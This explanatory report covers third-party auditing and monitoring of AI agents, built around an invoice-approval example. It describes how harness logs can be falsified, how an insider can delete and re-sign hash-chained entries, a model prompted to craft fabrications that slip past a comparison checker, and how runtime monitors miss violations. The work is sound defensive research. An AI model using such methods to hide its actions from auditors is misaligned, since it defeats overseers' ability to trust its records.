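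A requester can also ask too much. Cen and Alur list trade secrets among the main reasons why companies limit auditors' access, and even yes-or-no answers can reveal them. Suppose a competitor poses as a customer to find out what the company paid for a component. It asks whether the price was above $50,000, then whether it was above the midpoint of the remaining range, and so on. For a price in whole dollars below $100,000, 17 questions are enough, because 2¹⁷ is 131,072. Each question looks harmless on its own, so the company should see the whole list before agreeing to any of it, and the checker should refuse questions that the policy does not require. Software can also enforce some of these limits.

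The last misuse is changing the rule after seeing the record, as when a customer decides that two invoices of $6,000 were one purchase. Zhao tells auditors to agree the decision rule with the operator before examining any records. If the customer, the company and the audit firm all sign and date the claim, nobody can quietly revise it. This fails if the customer has already read part of the record, for instance in a monthly statement, so the safest time to sign is before the period begins.

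Early notice lets the company look for loopholes, because it then knows exactly what it has to satisfy. It could, for example, ask suppliers to split their invoices. Brundage and colleagues see the same danger in any measure that becomes a target. The customer can close the loophole in the next version of the policy, but not retroactively. Without changing the rule, it can also keep secret which invoices it has chosen to examine closely, publishing only a commitment to that choice until the log is closed.

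### Who appoints and pays the checker

A precise claim does not help much if the checker wants a particular answer. An auditor hired by the auditee can get access quickly and may already know the systems, but it also has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues want fees not to depend on the findings, but they add that this is insufficient, because the auditor may still fear losing the next contract. Outside funding does not remove the problem either. Developers take part in most AI assessments voluntarily, so even an assessor funded by donations may soften a finding to keep its access to future models.

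If the requester pays, the checker has less reason to please the auditee. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) briefly describes some evidence for this from credit ratings. Strobl and Xia compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. However, a checker that depends on the customer may share the customer's wish to escape a contract. And if fifty customers would all benefit from one audit of the purchasing agent, each has a reason to wait for another to pay. An insurer could pay instead, and Brundage and colleagues think insurers would want accurate answers because they have to price the risk.

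In a pool, a regulator or other outside body assigns the checker and pays it from a common fund, so neither side can reward it with further work. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, suggest a pool for advanced AI that assigns audits to firms by expertise. They recommend funding auditors with a mix of public money and industry fees. They caution that the most independent auditors may be slower and less flexible than private firms, and that public bodies in a jurisdiction the size of the EU or US might need hundreds of audit staff.

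This advice rests on nine case studies of how American industries organise audits. Public bodies tended to be more involved where failures could badly hurt outsiders, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive and checking was expensive. In aviation, public bodies help design the audit, collect the evidence and judge it, whereas private auditors collect and judge the security evidence for radio devices. The case studies describe who does the work but did not measure the quality of the audits.

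### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues measured this in a two-year randomised experiment with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, a heavily industrial Indian state. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had needed a yearly environmental audit from a certified private firm, which the plant chose and paid. The auditor was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the plant's air and water. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, though proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. The low price suggests that auditors often skipped the measurements.

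The study covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Half the eligible plants, 233 in all, entered a new system in 2009, and the other 240 kept the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
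- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the probability of a back-check but not when one would happen.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

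To score accuracy, the researchers subtracted each pollutant's back-check reading from its audit reading and divided the difference by the standard deviation of the back-checks. They averaged the results for water and air separately, then averaged those two figures. A score of zero meant that the auditor's readings matched the back-checks on average.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked plants in the old system, without warning the auditors. The readings for airborne particles show what had been happening. Under the old system, auditors reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, but 59% of the back-checks exceeded it. The false readings clustered just under the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention:

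| Particle readings at 75–100% of the legal limit | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Plant chooses and pays the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported a compliance rate 29 percentage points higher than the back-checks found. The new system cut this excess by 23 points, or about 80%. Some false reporting remained, as the table shows. Many firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules. The improvement is therefore not explained by better auditors joining the new system.

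About six months after the last audits, average pollutant levels were also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the plants under the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made the largest reductions. Those plants risked the most from an honest report, since the regulator kept closures and power cuts mainly for extreme violations. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group also enlarged the estimate, which drops to 0.11 when the researchers cap the top 1% of readings.

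The regulator adopted random assignment and double-checking in January 2015, according to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the research.

### What the experiment can tell AI auditors

The experiment tested its changes as a package, so it can't show that any one of them would work alone. Duflo and colleagues explain why they probably need each other, and a simple inequality captures most of their reasoning. An auditor profits from a false clean report if

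*V* + *c* > *dL*,

where *V* is the future business and side payments it earns by pleasing the client, *c* is the cost of the measurements it skips, *d* is the chance of getting caught and *L* is what it then loses. Random assignment and a flat fee reduce *V*, but an auditor whom nobody checks still saves *c*. Back-checks raise *d*. Better pay raises *L*, because a disbarred auditor gives up more income, but that deters nobody if *d* is zero. Reported pollution did jump by 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, which suggests that it had an effect of its own. The researchers had not randomised that step separately, though. An AI regulator that copied only the pool, without re-checking any of the work, would be trying something that the experiment did not test.

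The experiment also dealt with quantities that a second technician could measure at the same outlet with the same method. This kind of re-check suits the rule about invoices even better, because a stored log does not change between checks. It works poorly for a claim that a model's safeguards resist misuse. Brundage and colleagues report that small differences in how evaluators set up a test, or in the version of the model they receive, can substantially change the result. Two honest evaluators may therefore disagree, and a bonus for matching the re-check could penalise the one who found a weakness the other missed.

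Gujarat had two other advantages. Its plants were legally required to submit audits, whereas an AI developer that volunteers for assessment can refuse the auditor that a pool assigns. The auditors were also largely interchangeable, and they had more capacity than the experiment could use. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's affairs, which would suit complicated AI systems. The experiment is good evidence that the same auditors report differently when the auditee stops choosing and paying them and someone checks their work. The size of the effect in AI is unknown.

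### Safeguards against shopping for an auditor

Auditor shopping means looking for the auditor most likely to give a favourable opinion. It works even if every auditor is honest. Suppose each one independently has a 20% chance of wrongly clearing a company that breaks the rules. A company that hires *k* of them and publishes only the best result passes with probability

1 − 0.8ᵏ,

which is 49% for three auditors and 67% for five. The customer in the invoice audit avoids this by naming the audit firm before anyone sees the log.

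Where developers still choose their own auditors, Brundage and colleagues propose that audit firms disclose their financial ties to the auditee, avoid depending on one client for much of their revenue, and keep consulting separate from auditing. Under their proposal, lead auditors would hold no direct shares in the company, and people who move between an AI company and an auditor would observe a cooling-off period. Standard contract terms would replace the confidential agreements that developers now negotiate case by case, so that a company cannot favour the auditor that accepts the least access or the weakest reporting duties. They would also like an oversight body that can inspect auditors and withdraw their accreditation. Such a body would need to see every engagement, including any the company abandoned, to stop companies from hiding unfavourable opinions.

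Gujarat's old audit system gives reason to doubt that such restraints are enough. Auditors needed technical qualifications and fresh certification every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its licence for a false report. Auditors still misreported on a large scale, because plants paid them and hardly anyone checked the readings. Brundage and colleagues accept that disclosure and cooling-off periods do not remove the basic conflict of interest. They want progress by the end of 2026 on other ways of paying auditors, though they do not yet recommend one.

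The main practical objection is that too few people are qualified. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised safety evaluators had perhaps a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI. Many other experts own shares in the companies that need auditing, so strict rules could exclude much of the available talent. Revenue limits would also be hard to meet. Other professions often consider a firm's independence threatened when one client provides 10% or 15% of its annual fees, but an auditor that specialises in a handful of AI developers could hardly stay below that. The shortage also makes random assignment difficult, because an expert on deception by models cannot replace one on biological weapons.

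Brundage and colleagues suggest letting recent employees of AI companies work as subcontractors on narrow technical questions, under a lead auditor without such ties. They also suggest training academics to enlarge the pool. Using these subcontractors is reasonable if the report names them and their interests, but it gives experts with conflicts of interest influence over the questions the lead auditor is least able to judge. The shortage is much less serious for exact rules about ordinary records, like the one on invoices above $10,000, so a customer with such a claim has little excuse for letting the company pick the auditor.

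## The monitor: recording what the system did

Even when a customer chooses an audit firm carefully, the firm works from a record that someone else made. The monitor's position determines what it can record and who could change the record afterwards.

### Five places for a monitor

| Position | What it can record | What it misses | Who could alter the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent's software | Prompts, model replies, tool calls and results | Whatever the software fails to write down | Whoever runs the software, and sometimes the agent |
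| The model provider's logs | Every request to the model and every reply | What the agent did with the reply | The provider |
| A gateway between agent and tools | Every action sent through it, with amounts and recipients | The conversation behind the action, and actions that take another route | Whoever runs the gateway |
| The user's device | What the user saw, typed and clicked | Work on the company's servers, and other users' sessions | The user, or anyone who controls the device |
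| A network link | All data crossing the link | Activity that never crosses it, and the meaning of encrypted data | Whoever controls the recording device |

An agent consists of a language model and the program that runs it, called a *harness*. The harness passes messages between the model and its tools, and normally also writes the log. It has access to more of the agent's activity than any other monitor, but readers have to trust its log. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks in *Hearsay* and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness. Thirteen kept nothing of the kind, and the other three kept a log that the harness wrote.

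Such logs can be misleading even when nobody intends it. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call per reply. If the model sends more than one, the harness rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records were missing tool calls for this or a similar reason, with no sign of the omission. Across five harnesses, 33 of 365 unaltered records would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

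The company that serves the model keeps its own copy of the requests and replies, which the auditee cannot edit as it could a copy on its own server. Dai and colleagues retrieved a provider's copies of 708 model calls, and every one matched their own outside log byte for byte. However, the provider's logs end at the model's reply, so they would show that the model had written an order to pay invoice 117 but not whether the bank received it.

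A gateway is more useful for answering the customer's question because it records the payment order itself, with the amount and the payee. But it would miss payments that an employee made through the bank's website, or that the agent made through another connection nobody had closed.

The purchasing agent's user is the manager who approves invoices. Only a monitor on the manager's phone could record what the approval screen displayed at 10:40, such as the supplier's name and the amount. However, its record would not include payments the agent made without asking, and a manager who had approved an invoice too late could alter the record.

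A device on the network link copies all traffic, including any from a program the company forgot to mention. Most of what it copies is encrypted or in fragments, so someone else has to explain what it means.

A monitor can't record everything the system does from any one position, so any important audit needs two records kept by different parties. In the invoice audit, these are the gateway log and the bank statement.

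### Invoice 117 as a chain of hashes

Suppose the gateway also logs each invoice's arrival and filing, so invoice 117 has five entries instead of three. Suppose also that the manager mistyped the amount and approved $2,400 instead of $12,400. The payment then breaks the rule because the approval is for a different amount, and someone wants to change the approval in the log to $12,400.

A real log would link its entries with a hash function such as SHA-256, which is impractical to compute by hand. A toy hash is enough to show the mechanism, although it would give no security. Turn each entry into a number *e*ᵢ by adding its time to its amount, so that 10:01 and $12,400 give 1,001 + 12,400 = 13,401. Then start from *h*₀ = 0 and compute

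*h*ᵢ = the remainder when 7*h*ᵢ₋₁ + *e*ᵢ is divided by 997.

| Entry | Original hash | Entry 3 changed to $12,400 | Entry 4 dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 10:01, invoice arrives, $12,400 | 440 | 440 | 440 |
| 2. 10:02, agent requests approval, $12,400 | 530 | 530 | 530 |
| 3. 10:40, manager approves $2,400 | 171 | 201 | 171 |
| 4. 10:41, agent sends payment order, $12,400 | 680 | 890 | – |
| 5. 10:42, agent files invoice, $12,400 | 256 | 729 | 681 |

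If the forger edits only the amount in entry 3, the stored hash of 171 no longer matches the 201 that anyone can compute from the entry. Correcting that hash moves the mismatch to entry 4, and correcting entry 4 moves it to entry 5. If the forger corrects every hash to the end of the chain, the last one becomes 729, but the payments firm signed 256. The forger cannot sign 729 without the firm's private key.

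An insider who controls the signing key can delete an entry and still produce a log that passes the checks. The last column of the table shows the log after the insider deletes the payment order, recomputes the final hash as 681 and signs it. The remaining entries record an invoice, a request, an approval and a filing, but no payment, so the rule has nothing to apply to. Every hash and signature is correct. Numbering the entries would not help, because the insider could renumber them before signing.

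In Zhao's worked case about an agent that sends emails, the agent's signed, hash-chained log passes every check. The log lists three external emails with attachments, but the mail gateway recorded four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, somebody may have removed the entry, or a person may have used the account. An auditor cannot tell which of these happened from the log alone.

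### Outside witnesses

An outsider who holds a checkpoint can expose a re-signed chain. If the gateway had sent the hash 256 to the customer at 10:45, the insider's shorter chain would fail, because none of its entries has that hash. The customer does not need to see the entries to act as a witness. A public timestamping service can also hold the checkpoint, as in the outside log that Dai and colleagues built.

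Busy logs usually arrange the hashes in a tree. The software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one value, the *root*, remains. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose that an outsider witness these roots, as in Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for website certificates. The tree allows two checks. An *inclusion proof* shows that a particular entry is in the log, and needs only about 20 hashes for a million entries. The customer can use it to confirm that invoice 117 is there without seeing anyone else's invoices. A *consistency proof* shows that today's log extends yesterday's without changing any of it.

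A witness can only detect changes to records covered by a root it has already received. If the gateway sends a root every hour, an insider has until 11:00 to remove a payment made at 10:41 without the witnesses noticing. More frequent roots shorten this period. An operator could also keep two versions of the log and send a different root to each customer, so the witnesses have to compare the roots they receive.

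A witness also cannot detect an entry that was false when the gateway wrote it, so Ghanem and Al-Bander's highest grade for evidence requires secure hardware or a cryptographic proof.

### Comparing two records of the same run

Dai and colleagues tested whether a hash chain can reveal that a log was falsified by the harness writing it. In 14 runs, they made a coding agent's harness omit the model's reply from its log, and in 14 others they made it add a sentence the model had not written. The harness's own hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs, but a second log that they kept outside the harness revealed every falsification.

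The second log recorded activity at the two points that a harness cannot avoid. A relay copied every request to the model and every reply, while separate software recorded each process that the agent started and each file that it changed. A short program then compared this log with the harness's own record. Anything found only in the second log was an omission from the harness's record, and anything found only in the harness's record was a fabrication or a rewrite.

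In the strictest test, the researchers fixed the comparison rules before they made any of the 84 runs. They altered copies of 66 records, and the program detected 64 of the alterations. It found no fabrications or rewrites in the 84 clean records, and the omissions it reported there were calls that SWE-agent had actually lost. In an earlier test on five record formats, the program detected 109 of 115 alterations, but it also wrongly flagged 37 of 115 clean records under the exceptions the researchers had named in advance. They reduced this to 1 only by adding exceptions after reading the records, so the later test is better evidence.

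Reading the records more carefully could not replace the second log. When three AI models read the records without it, one flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the clean ones. Another flagged 85% of the altered copies, but also 42% of the clean ones. Human readers, deciding by a majority of three, flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the clean ones. All of these readers had only one account of the run, and a well-made alteration leaves that account internally consistent.

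The ledger's process log can expose a falsehood that its copy of the model's traffic repeats. In another experiment, added software changed a failing test result to a pass before the result reached the model or the traffic copy. The copy therefore contained the same falsehood, which misled an AI model that read the ledger. The process log still held the test program's failure code, which exposed the change in all 11 runs that had a failing result to change. The check raised no alarms in 14 control runs. An auditor of the purchasing agent would need the approval server's own record for the same reason. If the harness sent the model a false message that the manager had approved invoice 117, even a perfect copy of the conversation would show that approval.

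The researchers also gave a model the comparison rules and asked it to add fabrications that the program would miss. All 65 attempts with new text failed, but all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the record succeeded. A stricter version, which allowed each ledger item to support only one entry, caught all 50 attempts in the second round. It also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness.

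The coding tasks lasted at most seven minutes, and one operator ran the ledger. An operator that controls both logs could falsify both, unless a party such as the model provider holds another copy. The results still support keeping a second record rather than adding more cryptography to the first.

### Coverage, authorisation and completeness

A record has integrity if nobody has altered its entries. Its coverage is the share of the relevant behaviour that it contains. A log can have perfect integrity but poor coverage, and Zhao gives three conditions for agent records that distinguish the two properties.

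The first condition is that an independent record covers what the system did. Financial auditors test for this by starting from an outside source and looking for the matching entry in the books. Suppose the bank statement for March shows 214 payments by the agent, and the gateway log contains 211 of them. Checking each payment on the statement against the log reveals the three that the gateway missed. Starting from the log instead would reveal any payment that the gateway logged but the bank never made.

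The gateway logged 211 of the 214 payments on the bank statement, a coverage of 98.6%. The three missing payments still matter, because gaps in a log are not a random sample. If somebody deliberately sent payments around the gateway, those three are the most likely to have broken the rule. The percentage also depends on the statement being complete. A payment from an account that the customer does not know about would appear in neither record.

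The second condition, authorisation, requires evidence that a person approved the exact action, including the details that determine its effect. For a payment, these are the invoice, the amount and the payee's account. If the gateway had recorded only "manager approved invoice 117", the mistyped approval for $2,400 would have passed as approval for the full $12,400. Current guidance does not always require these details. Zhao found that the minimum audit fields in a draft internet standard for AI agent identity include the action requested but omit details such as the recipient.

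The third condition is that the auditor check completeness separately from integrity. Zhao proves that signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints on the auditee's own entries are never enough to support a claim that every action followed the policy. Every signature and checkpoint stays valid when a forbidden action is missing from the log, so this follows from the result about two versions of March that leave the same records.

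These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, because Zhao's model assumes that the independent writer is accurate. A gateway with a faulty clock or a careless operator may produce inaccurate records.

### The declared-scope rule

Even an honest monitor with a well-protected log can record part of something and present it as the whole. Ghanem and Al-Bander report that a provider of verification services studied its own records of 4,734 reads of 3,413 public web addresses. The provider excluded 82 addresses (2.4%) because it may have read them only partially. For 74 of them, the response was exactly 8,388,608 bytes long, the most the provider's software would read. The other eight returned compressed responses that the software cut off at the same limit.

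A provider can hash half a page of a record, sign the hash and have it witnessed. It can then prove that nobody has changed that half since, but the hash provides no evidence about the rest of the page.

The provider also found 298 pages whose hash had changed between readings. The byte count was unchanged in 294 of them, so a monitor that compared only lengths would have missed 98.7% of the changes. It would also miss a change from $12,400 to $72,400 on an invoice. These figures describe one provider's web records, so they do not show how often monitors of AI agents make similar errors.

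Ghanem and Al-Bander's response is to require a declaration of scope with every record that a conclusion depends on. It has three parts, which the payments firm might complete like this for March:

| What to declare | The gateway log for March |
|---|---|
| Whether the observation was complete | No: the gateway recorded nothing from 14:00 to 15:10 on 9 March |
| The population it came from | All approvals and payment orders that the purchasing agent sent through the gateway |
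| What the monitor excluded, and why | 12 test payments of $0, because no money moved |

A record without a declared scope can support conclusions only about what the monitor observed, however well protected the record is. Ghanem and Al-Bander keep scope separate from the grade for evidence because somebody can tamper with a complete record, and secure hardware can protect an incomplete one. They also ask auditors to publish the share of important records that have a declared scope.

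The declaration is itself a statement by the monitor, so the audit firm should test it. The firm can check the bank statement for payments between 14:00 and 15:10 on 9 March and ask to see the 12 test payments. The rules on incomplete records govern what the firm should conclude if some payments from that period remain unexplained.

### C-Trace: attempts and permitted actions

Some monitors can block an action as well as record it, and how they log a blocked action affects what an audit finds. Suppose the agent tries to pay invoice 117 at 10:20, before the manager has approved it, and the gateway stops the payment. The agent tries again at 10:41 and succeeds. If the log treats the first attempt as a payment, the checker will report a violation even though no money moved at 10:20. If the gateway leaves the attempt out of the log, nobody will learn that the agent tried to break the rule.

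C-Trace, the system in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, keeps two records. The *audit trace* contains every event the monitor observed and its decision to allow, edit or block each one. The *accepted trace* leaves out blocked events, and the agent and the later rule checks use this version. A requester should say which trace its claim is about. For example, a claim that the agent never paid without approval is about the accepted trace, but a claim that it never tried to needs the audit trace, which includes blocked attempts.

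C-Trace enforces four principles of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law: obtaining consent, using data only for declared purposes, collecting no more data than necessary, and deleting data on request. Compliance with each depends on what happened earlier in a conversation. For instance, if a user writes "I already consented to marketing yesterday", C-Trace does not count this as consent, because only the application's own opt-in mechanism can create a consent event. If the agent then tries to send a marketing email, the monitor blocks it and records the attempt in the audit trace.

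The evaluation used four agents, for shopping, air travel, medicine and opening bank accounts. Each faced 400 conversations designed to provoke a violation and 100 legitimate ones. The researchers set up the agents never to refuse a request, so that all the protection had to come from the monitor. Without it, some kinds of attack succeeded every time. Filters that checked one message at a time caught many requests for excessive data but missed most violations that depended on earlier events.

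When every event carried the correct labels for the personal data it contained, C-Trace blocked all the violations and none of the legitimate requests. This mainly shows that the software applies its rules correctly, because the rules are bound to catch a perfectly labelled violation. The results with faulty labels are more informative. When the monitor randomly missed 10% of the labels, up to 12% of violations got through, depending on the agent and the type of attack. When it added wrong labels at the same rate, it raised false alarms in up to 16% of legitimate conversations. At a 50% error rate, these figures rose to 60% and 54%.

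C-Trace depends on recognising an email address or a government ID number when one appears in ordinary text. It also runs inside the agent's process, and whoever runs the agent can alter C-Trace's log. For a third-party audit, the company would have to send regular hashes of the log to an outsider, and the auditor would still want a second record to compare with the log.

### Capturing evidence first and evaluating it later

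C-Trace's mistakes come from having to interpret each event as it happens. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes a monitor that interprets nothing. This working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research non-profit, describes how rival countries could check each other's use of AI computers under a treaty. The country under inspection is the auditee, which the paper calls the prover. The other country, the verifier, is both requester and checker.

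The design has five steps:

1. Simple devices called network taps copy the traffic entering and leaving a group of AI servers, and compute a hash for each batch of data.
2. Only the hashes leave the site. Both countries store them, and the inspected country recomputes them to make sure that the taps have sent nothing else.
3. The inspected country keeps the data itself, or the means to reproduce it, and can add a list of what each stretch of data was, such as the answer to a particular request.
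4. At any later time, the other country picks hashes at random. The inspected country must feed the matching data into an isolated set of computers at its own site.
5. Computers that each side trusts, and others that a third party trusts, check the data against the hashes, rerun the AI computation and apply the treaty's rules. Only a short result leaves, and only if the computers agree.

If the data is missing or does not match its hash, the inspected country fails the check outright. If the rerun gives a different result, or the computers' results don't match each other, the two sides investigate.

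This separation lets the monitor be very simple. A tap that only copies and hashes traffic gives an attacker little to exploit, whereas software that judges whether an AI system served a forbidden purpose is complicated and will contain errors. Errors in that software are easier to correct than errors in the tap, because the parties can't recover traffic the tap missed but can rerun improved software on old data. A cheat would therefore have to guess what future software might detect.

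Because the commitments come before the checks, small random samples are enough. According to Cankaya, 3,000 clean checks give 95% confidence that no more than 0.1% of the computations break the rules, however many there were in total. The purchasing company's customer could use the same arrangement on a small scale. The payments firm would keep the log and send the customer a hash of it every hour, and in April the audit firm would choose which hours to open.

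The taps do not record traffic between servers inside the group, and a determined country might bypass them by sending data out by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya suggests using shielding, filters and jamming to limit these hidden channels to less than a few thousand bits per second, since eliminating them is much harder. The rerun must also match the original exactly, which requires a record of the hardware, the model's weights, the software versions and how many requests the servers processed together.

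Nobody has built the complete system. Packet-capture equipment already monitors stock exchanges, but Cankaya presents the overall design as a draft for others to criticise. The paper leaves open how much of the traffic leaving a data centre the inspected country could explain by recomputing it. It also leaves the procedure for investigating failed matches to be negotiated, although a failed match could come from cheating, a software bug or a bit flipped by a cosmic ray.

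## The checker: turning a record into a verdict

Once the audit firm has the record, it must work out what each entry means and then decide whether the order of events satisfies the policy. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* argues for separating these steps because language models are often good at recognising an event but worse at reasoning about the order of many events. An ordinary program can check the order without error, but it cannot determine whether "fine, go ahead" is an approval.

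### Labelling the entries

A *labelling function* maps each point in a record to the relevant statements that are true there. For one invoice above $10,000, the audit firm needs only two labels:

- *appr*: a named manager approves this invoice for its full amount.
- *pay*: the agent sends a payment order on this invoice.

The gateway stores the type of event, the invoice number and the amount in separate fields, so a few lines of code can assign both labels. If the manager mistyped the amount and approved $2,400 for invoice 117, that entry would not get the label *appr*. Labelling is harder if managers approve by email, because a trained classifier, a language model or a person then has to decide whether a message approves an invoice and, if so, which one.

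Labels leave out most of what an entry contains, and a label that leaves out too much can hide a violation. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) tested this with software that controls an agent handling computer incidents. The agent could send a report about an incident only after someone had approved that incident, and other rules covered the report's destination and content. Six of eight requests to send a report broke a rule, and with full labels the software blocked only those six. When the incident's identity was removed from the labels, approval for one incident counted for another, and one forbidden report was sent. The audit firm would make the same mistake if *appr* meant only that a manager had approved some invoice.

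### The approval rule as a formula

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a notation that engineers use to specify how software and hardware must behave over time. It adds a few operators to the ordinary "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "or" (∨):

| Written | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ○*a* | *a* is true at the next entry |
| ◇*a* | *a* is true now or at some later entry |
| □*a* | *a* is true now and at every later entry |
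| *a* U *b* | *b* is true now or later, and *a* is true at every entry before that |

A natural attempt at the approval rule is ¬*pay* U *appr*, meaning that the agent makes no payment until a manager approves. This is too strict, because U requires the approval to happen eventually. An invoice that the manager rejects and the agent never pays would break the rule. The formula therefore needs an alternative:

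φ = (¬*pay* U *appr*) ∨ □¬*pay*.

In words, the agent either makes no payment before an approval or makes no payment at all. LTL cannot express "the same invoice", so the checker uses one copy of φ for each invoice above the limit.

TRAC (Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance), the algorithm in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, rewrites the formula after every entry so that it states what the rest of the record must still satisfy. This technique is called *progression*. For simple statements *a* and *b*, the two operators in φ follow these rules:

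- □*a* stays as it is if *a* is true at this entry, and otherwise becomes False.
- *a* U *b* becomes True if *b* is true at this entry. If only *a* is true, it stays as it is, and if neither is true, it becomes False.

On invoice 117 the rewriting goes like this:

| Entry | Label | Formula afterwards | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02, agent requests approval | none | φ | not settled yet |
| 10:40, manager approves $12,400 | *appr* | True | satisfied |
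| 10:41, agent sends payment order | *pay* | True | satisfied |

TRAC reaches its verdict at 10:40, before any payment, because every later payment on invoice 117 will come after the approval. If the manager had approved at 10:55, both halves of φ would have become False at 10:41, and the late approval could not have changed that. TRAC also saves the entries that changed the formula, so the audit firm can show the customer which event decided each case. The formula would still let the agent pay the invoice twice, so a ban on duplicate payments needs a separate formula.

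TRAC's third verdict, "not violated or satisfied yet", covers cases that depend on the future. For some rules, a finite record can never show a violation. One example in the paper is the rule that the agent must eventually pay every valid invoice it receives. The agent might still pay an unpaid invoice later, so a requester who wants a definite verdict has to add a deadline. The approval rule has a milder version of this problem. If the manager has not approved an invoice by 31 March and the agent has not paid it, φ is still unsettled. The customer's claim covers only March, so the audit firm can count that invoice as compliant.

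### When the approval entry is missing

If the record has no entry at 10:40, the formula is still φ after the request at 10:02 and becomes False at the payment, so TRAC returns "violated". That verdict is correct if the approval log is complete, because the absence of an entry then means that nobody approved the invoice.

If a storage fault erased the log between 10:02 and 10:41, the audit firm has to consider two histories:

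| Point in the record | If nobody approved in the gap | If the manager approved in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02, request | φ | φ |
| The gap | φ | True |
| 10:41, payment | False | True |

The surviving entries are the same in both histories but the correct verdicts are opposite, so the firm should report that invoice 117 is undecidable on this record. This differs from "not settled yet" because further entries will not help, though recovering the lost ones might.

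Ferrando proves that a checker can give the exact answer in every case only if histories that need different answers never look the same to it, a condition much like Zhao's result about two versions of March. A checker that must choose between "compliant" and "violated" will therefore be wrong in some cases, however good its software is. An honest company with a broken disk fails if the checker treats every gap as a violation, but a dishonest company can pass by deleting entries if gaps count as compliance.

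A gate that controls payments as they happen can reasonably be stricter and refuse whenever the evidence is unclear, though it will then stop some legitimate actions. In Ferrando's test, software blocked both legitimate reports when it received the requests to send reports but none of the approvals. A company can recover from a wrongly blocked payment by finding the approval and trying again. But an auditor should not guess, because others may use its statement about the past to end a contract.

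A gap in the log does not make every invoice undecidable. The gateway recorded nothing from 14:00 to 15:10 on 9 March, but suppose that its log is otherwise complete and the bank statement gives the time of each payment:

| Invoice above $10,000 | Approval in the log | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Agent paid at 13:30 | None | Violated, since an approval during the gap would have come too late |
| Arrived at 13:40, agent paid at 14:30 | 13:50 | Compliant |
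| Arrived at 13:40, agent paid at 14:30 | None | Undecidable |
| Arrived at 15:20, agent paid at 16:00 | None | Violated, since the invoice arrived after the gap |

Under the customer's decision rule, either violation in this table alone contradicts the claim about March. Without them, the undecidable invoice would leave the claim undecidable too. The audit firm should name each undecidable invoice and its missing entries, because the company may have another record that resolves the question. The firm should also distinguish "undecidable" from a failure of its own software, as Ferrando does. If the checker crashes, the firm needs to run it again, but the company does not have to find more evidence.

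### What TRAC's proof covers

*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* proves that TRAC is sound. If TRAC returns "violated", no continuation of the record can satisfy the formula, and if it returns "satisfied", no continuation can violate it. The proof assumes that the labelling function never assigns a false label or omits a relevant one. It also takes the record and the formula as given, so the verdict can still be wrong if an entry is lost or the formula misstates the policy.

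TRAC can also fail to recognise that a formula is already settled. For example, ◇*appr* ∨ □¬*appr* means that a manager approves at some point or never does, which is true of every possible record. Progression leaves the formula unchanged until an approval arrives, so TRAC reports "not yet". The paper cites Bauer and Falcone's argument that such formulas are rare in practice.

Labelling errors are a bigger concern, since a single one can reverse a verdict. Suppose a language model labels the manager's message "I'll look at 117 this afternoon" as an approval. The formula becomes True and stays True, so an unapproved payment passes. If the model instead misses a real approval, the formula becomes False at the payment and the company appears to have broken the rule. Suppose a company correctly approved and paid 100 large invoices, and the model independently misses 1% of approvals. The chance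 of at least one false violation is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%,

and one violation is enough to contradict the claim for the whole month. The audit firm should therefore read the entries behind every reported violation. Violations that the checker missed are harder to find, because no alarm tells the firm where to look.

A second check that does not use the same labels can catch what the first misses. In another of Ferrando's tests, a program that checked the order of events let through a report containing a secret, because the report was wrongly labeled as containing none. A separate program that read the report's text blocked it. Each program alone allowed two of the six forbidden actions, but together they allowed none. The test was small and its cases were built for the purpose, so it does not show how often a second program would help in practice.

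TRAC has a variant that starts again from the original formula after each "satisfied" or "violated", so that one bad label does not permanently decide the outcome. Restarting does not suit every rule. On invoice 117, the restart at 10:40 would erase the approval, and the variant would report the payment at 10:41 as a violation. Ferrando also warns that resetting a monitor can remove an approval that later decisions need. For φ, the audit firm should restart only after a violation.

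### TRAC compared with LLM judges

An auditor could skip formulas altogether and give a language model the log and the rules in plain English. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* compares TRAC with such *LLM judges* on logs from three simulated environments:

| Environment | The agent's task | One of its rules | Accuracy of model-assigned labels |
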